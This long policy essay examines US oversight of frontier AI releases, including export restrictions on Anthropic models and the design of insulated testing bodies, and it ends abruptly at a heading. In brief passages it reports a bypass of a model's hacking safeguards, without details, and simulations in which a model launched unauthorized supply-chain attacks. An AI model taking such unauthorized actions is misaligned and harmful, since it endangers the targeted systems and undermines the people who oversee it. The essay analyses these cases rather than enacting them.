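In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking. Trump's order of June 2 was largely a response, and Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, calls it a fundamental change from the earlier hands-off approach. The full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Trump gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to design a voluntary review with three parts:

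1. A developer can ask whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides, using classified tests of the model's hacking ability.
2. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defenses.

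The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, so the public may wait longer. The agencies got no new money for the work, and Trump left them to decide how capable a model must be to count as covered.

The order does not mention the testing center. The lead agencies must consult NIST's director, among other officials, but the NSA makes the main technical decision. The NSA is part of the Pentagon and uses frontier models itself. Three days after signing the order, Trump directed the national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their own staff, according to the Congressional Research Service. The NSA's expertise in hacking makes it a sensible choice to test models for that ability, but it may also want to use the abilities that make a model dangerous.

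The review is also narrow. The ability to help someone make a biological weapon would not by itself qualify a model for review, although the center's 2025 mission included biosecurity.

Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. Just Security argues that Trump would have needed authority from Congress to create such a system lawfully. But the clause only limits how officials may read that section. They can still restrict a model under another law, as they did ten days later.

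### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with added safeguards against hacking. According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a single anonymous source close to the company said that the government had helped test the model beforehand and had approved its release.

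Another company, reportedly Amazon, then warned senior officials that researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it had little to gain from a false alarm. Rozenshtein relates David Sacks's account that Anthropic considered the weakness minor and refused a request to fix it or withdraw the model.

At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter signed by Lutnick. The company would now need a license to give any foreign national access to either model, even one of its own employees in the United States. Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models, and he threatened criminal and civil penalties for violations. Americans could legally have kept using both models, but Anthropic could not separate them from foreign users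 at short notice.

Lutnick signed the letter, but in Transformer's assessment he had less influence than other people close to Trump, including Sacks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and chief of staff Susie Wiles. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, gave Congress a simpler explanation. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, but on an evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026).

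When a member asked Kessler whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he replied that the testing center handles such assessments. His answer is consistent with the center's small influence on the outcome if the center confirmed the weakness and others decided how much it mattered.

Kessler also acknowledged that no other department had formally reviewed the order. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary export license applications. Commerce instead used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a license. Such a letter takes effect at once, without public comment. That speed would be valuable in a real emergency, but it meant nobody had a formal chance to ask whether a narrower restriction would be enough.

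More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, soon signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. On June 26 Lutnick allowed certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown, but he did not address Fable 5. By June 30, after about two and a half weeks of negotiations, the department had partially reversed its order.

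### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick relied on two legal provisions. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets Commerce put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. The second lets Commerce require a license when an item might reach military intelligence users in certain countries.

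Both concern exports and similar transfers, so the order's legality depends largely on whether letting a foreigner use a model counts as exporting it. If Anthropic gave a foreign employee the model's weights, that would probably count as an export even inside the United States. But Fable's users only send prompts over the internet and get back answers, without ever receiving the weights.

Supporters of the order can offer two replies. Export rules define "technology" broadly enough to include information needed to develop a controlled item, and Rozenshtein thinks this arguably covers some of a model's answers, such as those that would help with a cyberattack. Foreign companies can also use distillation, training their own models on another model's answers to huge numbers of questions. Anthropic itself has accused DeepSeek and other Chinese developers of doing this.

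Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* casts doubt on both arguments. Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves, not particular answers. As for distillation, the export bureau wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not by itself count as a release. The bureau also lets companies share the machine-readable form of a program with foreigners in the United States, even though a determined expert could sometimes reconstruct the original code from it.

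Mayer Brown adds that the bureau issued three opinions between 2009 and 2014 that did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if Commerce already had that power. The military intelligence provision also names particular countries, whereas Lutnick's order applied to foreigners of any nationality. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority.

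The opponents have the better argument about ordinary users. Commerce probably could stop foreign employees from handling the weights, and its authority was clearest there. But Rozenshtein points out that some of those employees might be the researchers needed to repair the safeguards. Stopping them could therefore have made the problem worse.

Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a law with a fair, transparent process based on technical facts. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed a similar power days before the letter arrived.

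### An unpublished framework

OpenAI had a similar experience two weeks later, when it released GPT-5.6 on June 26 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called the restriction "bad news" and said the government had requested it. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

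CBS News (2026) reported that the administration finished the voluntary framework in August but had not published it by September 10. It was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models the framework covered, who had seen it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain's institute, which depends on access to American models.

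Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, calls the arrangement de facto licensing. He argues that officials set the standards, help choose who gets a model early and decide when the public can have it, and that every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic. Kessler came close to agreeing when he told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the June order's process. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached a similar conclusion in June, adding that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements for approval.

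A voluntary review can become hard to refuse. As a rough example, suppose a 30-day wait for review would cost a developer $300 million, a sudden ban would cost it $3 billion, and the review would remove the risk of a ban. The developer should then agree to the review if it thinks that risk is above 10%.

However, a real license would also give its holder some security. Anthropic reportedly had the government's approval and still lost its foreign market for Fable 5 three days after the launch. In that respect, the June system was worse for developers than licensing, because it delayed them without giving them permission they could rely on.

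Conner also worries that the government could show favoritism, for example by giving one political party early access to a powerful model and denying it to the other. He offers no evidence that this has happened, but outsiders would struggle to detect it under a secret framework. He concedes that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

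### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump did not say what powers the Super Intelligence Force would have when he announced it on October 4, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026). Intelligence director Jay Clayton leads the group, which includes officials from the Pentagon and the Federal Trade Commission and the head of the government's personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Bessent as members. None of these people runs the testing center.

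Clayton expects oversight to develop through discussion with companies, and compares this to how the financial industry worked out risk models with the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission. But those regulators can punish a bank or broker that ignores them, while a developer can legally ignore the testing center. He has said that "the risk of not being first is high", because falling behind would leave the country more exposed to its adversaries. If the task force takes that view of each release, developers who oppose a delay will have an easier argument to make than testers who want one.

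### Danger, grudge or improvisation

The administration can plausibly say that it promoted AI until the danger was clear and then acted. It restricted a leading American company's best models during what it considers a race with China, and it asked OpenAI to hold back too. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that such limits could slow American developers and help their Chinese rivals, so the administration was risking its own goal of promoting AI.

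The reported approval of Fable 5 is hard to reconcile with this account, unless the weakness surprised officials. The testing center's records from before June 9 and from the days before the order would show what officials knew and when. Amazon's warning, if it came in writing, would help show how serious the weakness was. A record of Anthropic's changes before the restrictions eased would show whether the government got the repair it wanted.

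Critics suspect a grudge, with some reason. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic, the White House had reportedly removed Burns over his time there, and the government had no reported plans to restrict rival models with similar abilities. OpenAI's experience weakens this suspicion, because the public had to wait 12 days for the government to approve GPT-5.6. But OpenAI received a request, not an order like the one Anthropic received. Sacks says that Anthropic first received a request and turned it down. If the messages between the company and the government confirm this, the different treatment is easier to defend. Officials should also be able to show that they tested other companies' models for the same weakness. If they never did, they will struggle to explain why they acted against only one developer.

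Improvisation explains more of the record than either of these accounts. The government reportedly approved a model, banned it for foreigners three days later under a law never used that way, and began to retreat within two weeks. Its testing center was short of money at the time and had just changed directors. The Brennan Center (2026) called the ban chaotic. Promotion was the normal policy throughout, and when the government acted as a regulator, people around the president made the decisions. Without a published standard, a real danger and a grudge could both still have influenced an improvised decision.

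The most important missing documents are the August framework and a record of how officials have applied it. A clear threshold, applied equally to every developer, would suggest that the government has since built a working system. If the framework mostly leaves the choice to officials, another company could receive a letter like Anthropic's and have no better idea how to avoid it.

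## Does the host ministry matter? AI oversight in other countries

The US testing center, part of a department devoted to growth, has had little influence. Britain's AI Security Institute has also always worked alongside officials who promote AI, but it kept publishing findings critical of American models after the US center had to stop. The European Union, Canada, South Korea and China have each combined promotion and oversight differently.

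### Britain's AI Security Institute

From its founding in November 2023 until July 2026, the institute belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which was also seeking partnerships with two of the companies whose models the institute tested. The department produced the government's plan for AI-driven growth, and one of the plan's aims was to be "the best state partner to those building frontier AI". Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* describes a government deal with OpenAI and a memorandum between the department and Anthropic, both meant to improve public services.

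In July 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the department. The institute moved to the Cabinet Office along with AI strategy and the job of spreading AI through the public sector, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). Its new host therefore promotes AI, as its old one did. The business department took over AI adoption in the wider economy. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, serves both departments, as a letter from a parliamentary committee chair shows (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). James Ball, in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (2026), worries that AI policy is now spread so thinly that nobody can grasp it.

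The AI Security Institute has since published findings that are probably unwelcome to developers. On September 28 it reported that in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unauthorized attacks on software supply chains more often than the company's earlier models did.

On December 1 the institute published results from its hardest hacking test, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Its earlier test networks had contained a planted weakness, but this one had none, and the institute had spent five months building and securing it. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, at a median of 15.4 hours and $168 each, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the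 results don't show what an ordinary user could do. But progress has been rapid, since the institute had reported the first model to beat a small, weakly defended network only in April, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

The December report is only modest evidence of independence, because the institute was agreeing with OpenAI, which had already rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for hacking ability. The institute tested the model from November 10 to 13, before its release, but the public saw the results about two weeks after the launch. The September finding is better evidence, because OpenAI had less reason to welcome it. Both reports concern an American company. Britain has a deal with OpenAI to protect, but a harsh report on Google DeepMind, which began in London and still employs many people there, would be a harder test of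 the institute's independence.

### Access without legal power

The institute's lack of legal power to make companies hand over models has caused it more visible trouble than its host ministry has. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the White House asked the leading developers to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute got its access back after 17 days. A fully independent British agency that relied on goodwill would have been just as vulnerable. A British law requiring access might not have solved the problem either, since the developers are mostly American and would have faced conflicting demands from two governments.

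*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, notes that under voluntary cooperation companies don't have to provide models before release or disclose incidents, and no action is required when the institute and a company disagree about safety. In October Narayan told developers not to release systems they couldn't adequately control (Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026)), but the committee found that the government lacked the power to stop them.

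The government had earlier promised to put the institute on a statutory footing, as recorded in SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, but no law had followed. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether the institute would get statutory powers, the minister began her answer by calling AI "the defining opportunity of our generation", according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). A promotional department may weaken oversight more by delaying legislation than by censoring reports. This is hard to prove in Britain's case, because the government also had another reason to delay, which was to avoid a quarrel with Washington.

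Closeness to power has helped the institute in other ways. Transformer reports that the institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and that the institute works with agencies such as the National Cyber Security Centre. On November 29 the institute wrote to Burnham that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The next day he read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee and promised to publish it (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Few regulators get such attention, which supports the case for keeping oversight near the center of government. But a prime minister who disliked the letter's message might have kept it private.

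### The duty to consider growth

British governments have mostly left existing regulators to oversee AI where people use it. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces this "pro-innovation" approach and proposes adding a flexible regulator for the most advanced AI development.

Section 108 of the Deregulation Act 2015 requires many existing regulators to "have regard to the desirability of promoting economic growth" when they carry out certain functions. They must also consider whether an intervention is necessary and proportionate. A regulator can still decide that safety matters more, but a company might challenge a decision that ignored growth. A former minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that regulators should balance principles for AI against these duties (Parallel Parliament (2026)).

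The duty is much weaker than the US Atomic Energy Commission's old instruction to encourage a nuclear industry, but it doesn't depend on which department a regulator belongs to. In 2024 ministers extended it to Ofcom, the communications regulator, which already operated at arm's length from government. They could also extend it to a new AI regulator, so even a separate agency might end up regulating AI and, to a small extent, promoting it. The duty has little effect on the AI Security Institute because the institute makes no regulatory decisions.

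### The European Union's AI Office

The EU's AI Office has the legal powers that the British institute lacks. It is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model and require a developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

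The Office also supports European AI companies and research. In February 2025 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, launched InvestAI, which aims to mobilize €200 billion of investment, including money for four "gigafactories" to train complex models. Privacy International sees this as part of a wider European shift toward deregulation.

The AI Act requires national authorities to be more independent than the AI Office. Under Article 70, they must use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias". The Act has no such rule for the Office, which it defines as a function of the Commission. The EU treaties, though, forbid commissioners to take instructions from national governments. That should protect the Office from a president who wants leniency for a French developer, but not from a commissioner who wants the EU's own investments to succeed.

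The Act provides some outside checks on the Office. A panel of independent scientists can formally alert it to a dangerous model, and developers can challenge fines at the EU's Court of Justice. The court is more likely to correct the Office when it is too harsh than when it is too lenient, because a developer that escapes a fine has no reason to sue.

Developers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine them until August 2, 2026. During the first year the Office worked with developers to follow a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed and Meta refused to sign. Four months with full powers is too short to tell whether promoting AI has made the Office lenient. Its treatment of Mistral, the leading French developer, will be more informative than its treatment of American companies, which an office that promotes European AI has less reason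 to spare.

### Canada's commissioner and South Korea's ministry

Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, introduced in June 2022, would have made the industry minister responsible for enforcing it. The minister could have named a senior official in the department as AI and data commissioner and chosen which powers to delegate to that official. Critics, including Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, objected that the commissioner would not be independent of a department that supports the industry. The government answered that policy and enforcement needed to develop together in a new field. It also said that writing the commissioner's role into law would separate the commissioner's work from the department's other activities. It later offered to strengthen the role.

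A new regulator could have learned a lot from the officials writing the rules. But a minister who delegates powers can take them back, and Japan's nuclear regulator was housed in a similar ministry before the Fukushima disaster. In April 2024 the Canadian government announced C$2 billion for AI computing power and C$5.1 million for the commissioner's office. Computers cost far more than officials, so the gap between these sums exaggerates the difference in priority. The bill lapsed in January 2025, when the government ended the parliamentary session, and the commissioner never started work.

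South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 22, 2026, makes the Ministry of Science and ICT responsible for both supporting the AI industry and enforcing rules on safety and transparency. The ministry can investigate a company and order it to correct a violation. But the largest fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the ministry promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines.

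The ministry chose the grace period, but legislators set the maximum fine at $20,000, which is too little to deter a large company, whichever regulator imposes it. The case of SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile carrier, shows how much the underlying law matters. In August 2025 the ministry picked a team led by the company to help build a national AI model. Later that month the Personal Information Protection Commission, a separate regulator, fined SK Telecom about 135 billion won for a data leak, about 4,500 times the AI law's maximum.

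The science ministry had not protected SK Telecom either, so the case is weaker evidence for separating promotion from regulation than it looks. In July the ministry had found the company at fault and told it to let customers cancel their contracts without a penalty. The case shows that a ministry can be tough on a company it favors, at least when millions of customers are angry and the violation is clear. The ministry might not face the same pressure over a hidden flaw in an AI model.

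### Zhang's argument about China

Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, argues that China regulates AI leniently because strict rules would hurt the state's own interests. The state invests in AI companies, supplies them with resources, buys their products and wants them to catch up with American rivals. In her view, China's recent AI rules do little to protect the public and mainly signal support for growth. She warns that the resulting delay in regulation could lead to accidents.

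The history of China's 2023 rules on generative AI supports her. The April draft made developers responsible for the accuracy of their training data. The final version, issued in July, asked them to take effective measures to improve that accuracy, and exempted systems not offered to the public. Several ministries that promote technology and industry signed the final rules along with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

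China's enforcement record fits her argument less well. A company offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion must pass a security assessment and register the chatbot. In 2025 the Cyberspace Administration said it had acted against more than 3,500 AI products in the first phase of a campaign against misuse. Chinese regulators have also punished companies the state wanted to succeed, as when the competition authority fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan in 2021.

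Chinese regulation seems lenient about some harms and strict about others. The Cyberspace Administration's main job is controlling online content, and it is strictest about AI when it involves political speech. A state stake in a company can also help control content. In 2021 a state-backed company took 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and got a board seat, which gave officials more influence than profit. Zhang's argument is therefore more convincing about accidents and consumer protection than about censorship. In her wider work on Chinese technology companies, she describes long periods of leniency followed by sudden crackdowns. That pattern matches the record, but it is hard to disprove because both mild and harsh regulation would fit it.

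### Comparing the five systems

| Body | Host | Legal powers | Budget | Publication | Observed conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Cabinet Office; technology department until July 2026 | None over developers | Almost $90 million, from Transformer's comparison with the US center | No statutory duty; publishes many findings | Reports flaws in American models |
| EU AI Office | European Commission | Can demand information, evaluate and restrict models; Commission can fine | Part of the Commission's budget | Commission must list models that pose systemic risk | Advice in the first year; fines possible since August 2026 |
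| Canada's proposed commissioner | Industry department | Only those the minister delegated | C$5.1 million announced | Minister could publish some violations | Never began work |
| South Korea's science ministry | Is itself the promoter | Investigations, corrective orders, small fines | Part of the ministry's budget | Companies report safety measures to the ministry | Grace period on fines |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Central government and Communist Party | Security assessments, registration, removal of services | Part of the regulator's budget | Lists registered services | Strict on content, milder on other harms |

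The British case shows that a ministry that promotes AI doesn't always silence the safety body it hosts. The table can't show how much more any of these bodies would have found or published under a different host, because their legal powers, funding and national interests also differ. It also omits findings that officials kept private. Britain could soon provide a better test, because the Cabinet Office now runs both the institute and the rollout of AI across the civil service. If the institute found a serious flaw in a model that thousands of officials had just begun to use, the Cabinet Office would have a direct reason to want the report delayed.

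## Designs for insulating AI oversight, and whether they can hold

A department can more easily delay an unwelcome test report when the testers have no legal right to publish it. Lawmakers could give them that right and protect their jobs, budget and access to models. But in the United States, the Supreme Court has recently weakened one of the strongest of these protections.

### A legal basis and a budget

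No statute establishes the US testing center, so commerce secretaries can rename it, rewrite its mission or close it. The AI Security and Innovation Act, sponsored by Representative Jay Obernolte, would establish it in law. The House Science Committee approved the bill 29 to 0 in June 2026.

The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would keep the center inside NIST, under a director appointed by the commerce secretary, and give it no power to regulate. The center would measure AI's risks but also support "continued leadership in the United States" in AI, so the law would give it something close to a dual mandate. The director would gain a place in any White House process on AI policy and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. That access would have been useful in June, when the center's findings had little influence,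 but officials could still ignore the assessments.

One clause might even make the center's work harder to use. It would bar any government from using information that a developer gives the center to regulate that developer's related activities. This may encourage companies to be candid, but if Commerce again restricted a model because of the center's tests, the developer could argue that the government had illegally used the company's cooperation against it.

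The bill would authorize $20 million a year, twice the center's 2026 appropriation, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. Obernolte himself called the sum "insufficient", according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He offered an amendment for $100 million but withdrew it. Transformer explains that a House rule had capped the figure at $20 million. The center could hire at most 15 experts on special pay, and the law would expire after five years.

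Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan had released a more ambitious draft, the Great American AI Act, on June 4 (Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026)). Its main terms appear in the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*:

- The center would get $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, plus fees from large developers and from the verifiers it licensed.
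- Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish a safety framework, follow it and hire a licensed verifier to check it.
- Violations could bring fines of up to $1 million a day, and federal or state attorneys general could ask a court to stop them.

Fees would make the center less dependent on Congress. A flat annual fee would be safer than a charge for each released model, which would give the center a financial reason to approve releases. But Roll Call reported that the center's authority would end three years after the law took effect, so opponents could close the center by declining to renew that authority.

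According to Transformer, the draft's three-year preemption of state laws left it almost no chance of passing in the current Congress, and its sponsors have tried to pass parts of it separately. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that Congress has not passed by early January.

### A duty to publish

Under the AI Security and Innovation Act, the center's director could publish test results but would not have to, so a director who owed his job to the commerce secretary could choose to publish nothing. Developers could also block publication of any information they had supplied.

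A stronger law would require the center to publish its conclusion on every model it tested by a fixed date. The center could keep its methods secret, since a working attack on a model's safeguards would help criminals. This would make it harder for a government that promotes AI, buys it or owns shares in it to hide a bad result, though it wouldn't stop a release. Officials could still get around the requirement by classifying the results or leaving the center too few staff to test much.

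A law for the AI center should also explicitly require publication of its reports. The Pentagon's test director must send Congress an annual report, including a version with no secrecy restrictions, but the law doesn't require the director to publish it. By July 31, 2026, the Pentagon had removed all of these unclassified reports from the test office's website, according to a letter from members of the armed services committees that the Office of Senator Warren (2026) released. The members argued that Congress had always intended the public to see the reports.

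### A new department

A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would put AI evaluation in the Energy Department, which has national laboratories and long experience with dangerous technology. But the department also promotes AI through programs such as the Genesis Mission, so an energy secretary would face much the same conflict as a commerce secretary.

The committee's version of the AI Security and Innovation Act would only let the commerce secretary study moving the center out of NIST. Under the Great American AI Act, the secretary would still choose the center's director. Moving the center to a new department or elsewhere within Commerce would not help if the president himself wanted a model released.

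### An independent commission

For most of the past century, Congress could have dealt with that problem by creating a commission. Its members would have served fixed terms, and the president could have fired them only for a reason such as neglect of duty. If the commission also had its own income and the power to block releases, neither the departments that promote and buy AI nor the president could have easily controlled it.

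The Supreme Court ruled out most of this insulation on June 29, 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*. In March 2025, Trump had fired the two Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service was "inconsistent with" his administration's priorities. The law allowed him to fire them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Court held 6–3 that this limit was unconstitutional.

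Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so he must be able to fire anyone who exercises it for him. The FTC exercises it by writing binding rules, deciding cases against companies and suing them. The justices overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed Congress to protect FTC commissioners from being fired without cause.

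An AI commission that could block a company's model would clearly be exercising executive power, so the president could fire its members at any time, even if Congress gave them seven-year terms. Justice Neil Gorsuch pointed out that agencies keep the powers Congress gave them, although "now the pen ultimately rests in the President's hand", as quoted in Epstein Becker Green's *What the Most Important Separate Opinion of the October 2025 Term*. A president could therefore use a powerful AI commission to favor one developer or punish another.

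Congress can still create independent bodies to assist it, as long as they exercise no executive power. On the same day, the justices upheld removal protection for the Federal Reserve's governors because of the Fed's distinct history, which no AI agency shares. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that the ruling may also affect ordinary civil servants and officials appointed by department heads. This matters for AI oversight because a president who could fire individual testers could put pressure on their work without firing their director.

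The more power Congress gives an AI body over companies, then, the less it can protect that body from the president.

### Tools other than job protection

In *Insulating Agencies* (2010), law professor Rachel Barkow looks beyond limits on firing officials to other tools, including secure funding and restrictions on the jobs officials may take when they leave. The *Slaughter* decision doesn't prevent Congress from using either. A rule barring commissioners from joining a frontier developer for several years after they leave would protect a commission from industry influence, but not from the president.

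Congress can also control how a commission makes decisions. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a quorum (a minimum number of members) or more than a simple majority of votes. If an AI commission has five seats, three of them held by the president's party, and needs four votes to act, the president's three allies can't clear a dangerous model on their own. Firing the other two members would still leave the three allies one vote short until the Senate confirms a replacement.

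This design works only if the law bans each release until the commission approves it. If developers could release a model unless the commission objected, the president could fire two members and leave too few votes to object. Presidents can now fire enough members to deprive an agency of its quorum, as a writer for the Yale Journal on Regulation points out. But a default ban would let a president halt every new release by emptying the commission. The Congressional Research Service also warns that such rules can make an agency slow or unable to act.

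### An incident investigator

A separate investigator, like the aviation accident board, could fault the regulator's decisions as well as the developer's.

Under the draft Great American AI Act, developers would report critical safety incidents to the testing center within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone faced an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the center would also license the verifiers, so it might have to investigate failures that its own licensees had missed. The House Science Committee has also approved the AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, which would have NIST collect voluntary reports of AI flaws in a national database. These reports would be useful to researchers, but a company that wanted to hide a flaw could choose not to report it.

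After *Slaughter*, it would be easier to protect an investigator from being fired by the president than a regulator. Roberts cited an earlier decision under which powers "of an investigative and informative nature" may merely assist Congress. Congress could therefore probably set up an AI incident board that it controls and whose members the president could not fire. The board would risk losing this protection if it could also punish companies. It would need a way to obtain developers' records, perhaps through a congressional committee's power to demand them. It would usually begin work only after a model had done harm.

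### A tester inside the buyer

In 1983 Congress created a Pentagon office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, to oversee tests of whether major weapons work under realistic combat conditions. The Senate voted for it 91 to 5 in response to scandals such as the malfunctions of the M16 rifle in Vietnam. A military eager for a new weapon may not test it hard enough, and the same could happen with an AI model.

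The law, in the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, protects the office in several ways:

- The director and staff are independent of the officials who buy weapons.
- The director can see any Pentagon record needed for the job and can speak to the defense secretary without anyone's approval.
- The annual report goes to the secretary and Congress at the same time. The military services may comment on it but can't hold it up.
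- The president may fire the director but must tell Congress why.

Another section of the U.S. Code stops major weapons from going beyond limited early production until operational testing is complete. None of these rules takes away the president's power to fire the director, so they should survive *Slaughter*.

They did not protect the office from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. In May 2025 he cut its staff from about 94 to 46 and ended its contractor support, which had provided another 100 to 200 people, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* (2025). Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) quotes him as saying the office performed "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed weapons delivery. He expected to save more than $300 million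 a year.

Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, agreed that the office had become burdensome and that scaling it back might make some sense. Greg Zacharias, the office's former chief scientist, predicted that it would "unquestionably fail" at its mission. He suspected that officials wanted to field projects such as the Golden Dome missile shield quickly, without testers there to find failures.

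The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has since found, in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), that the changes streamlined some processes but reduced the office's ability to oversee tests. Some staff had more work than they could handle or lacked the expertise for their programs. The lawmakers' letter to Hegseth cites further GAO figures showing that the office's authorized civilian posts, which may have included vacancies, fell from 126 to 30, while the programs it oversaw fell from 265 to 173. Programs per civilian post therefore rose from about two to nearly six. For about two months, staff also lost access to test data that a contractor had managed.

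GAO was also concerned that the military services might be using fast-track programs to avoid testing. Only 15 of roughly 110 such programs were on the office's list in February 2026. AI projects could easily avoid testing in the same way, because the Pentagon wants to adopt new models quickly.

The law already required the office to have "sufficient professional staff" but set no minimum. Congress responded to the cuts by requiring the Pentagon to request enough money for the office each year, which again leaves the Pentagon to decide how much is enough. Lawmakers also ordered a report within 60 days on how the cuts had affected testing. The office had not delivered it by May 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). A legal minimum for staff and money would have been harder to evade, though Congress would still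 have had to enforce it.

The Pentagon builds a few copies of a weapon before it builds hundreds, which leaves time to finish the tests, but it can give an AI model to a million users almost as easily as to ten. For an AI version of the office to work, the law would therefore have to limit the number of users, or the missions they could use the model for, until testing ended. It would also have to require a satisfactory result, because the rule for weapons only requires the Pentagon to complete the tests.

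### Outside assessors and the consent of Congress

In the voluntary review that Trump ordered in June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the standard for covered models and applies it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026) objects that nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centers, which do technical work for the government and don't depend on AI developers for money. It also proposes that NIST publish criteria for the "trusted partners" who get a model early, which would leave less room for favoritism.

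These centers could start soon, since they already have secure facilities and defense contracts. But the Pentagon, the NSA's parent department, would choose them. One of the suggested organizations, the Institute for Defense Analyses, supported the Pentagon's test office until Hegseth ended that work in 2025. An assessor that can lose its contract so quickly has a reason to avoid upsetting the Pentagon. The government would still make the final decision.

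The Institute for Law and AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes that Congress decide whether to allow the government's own riskiest uses of AI. Congress would ban AI by default in areas such as criminal investigations, domestic intelligence and military operations inside the country. Agencies could develop and test a system freely, but before they could use it, the president would have to send Congress a detailed plan covering the system's safeguards, users and test results, and Congress would have to pass an ordinary law allowing it. A new research office, with separate staff for the majority and minority parties, would help members judge the plan.

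Because the ban applies by default, a deadlocked Congress would leave it in place. That would protect people from surveillance but could block valuable uses for years. The institute concedes that Congress is gridlocked and short of expertise. Frequent model updates would add to Congress's work, although each law could approve certain kinds of changes in advance. The proposal would do nothing about models that companies sell to the public.

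### One unsafe model

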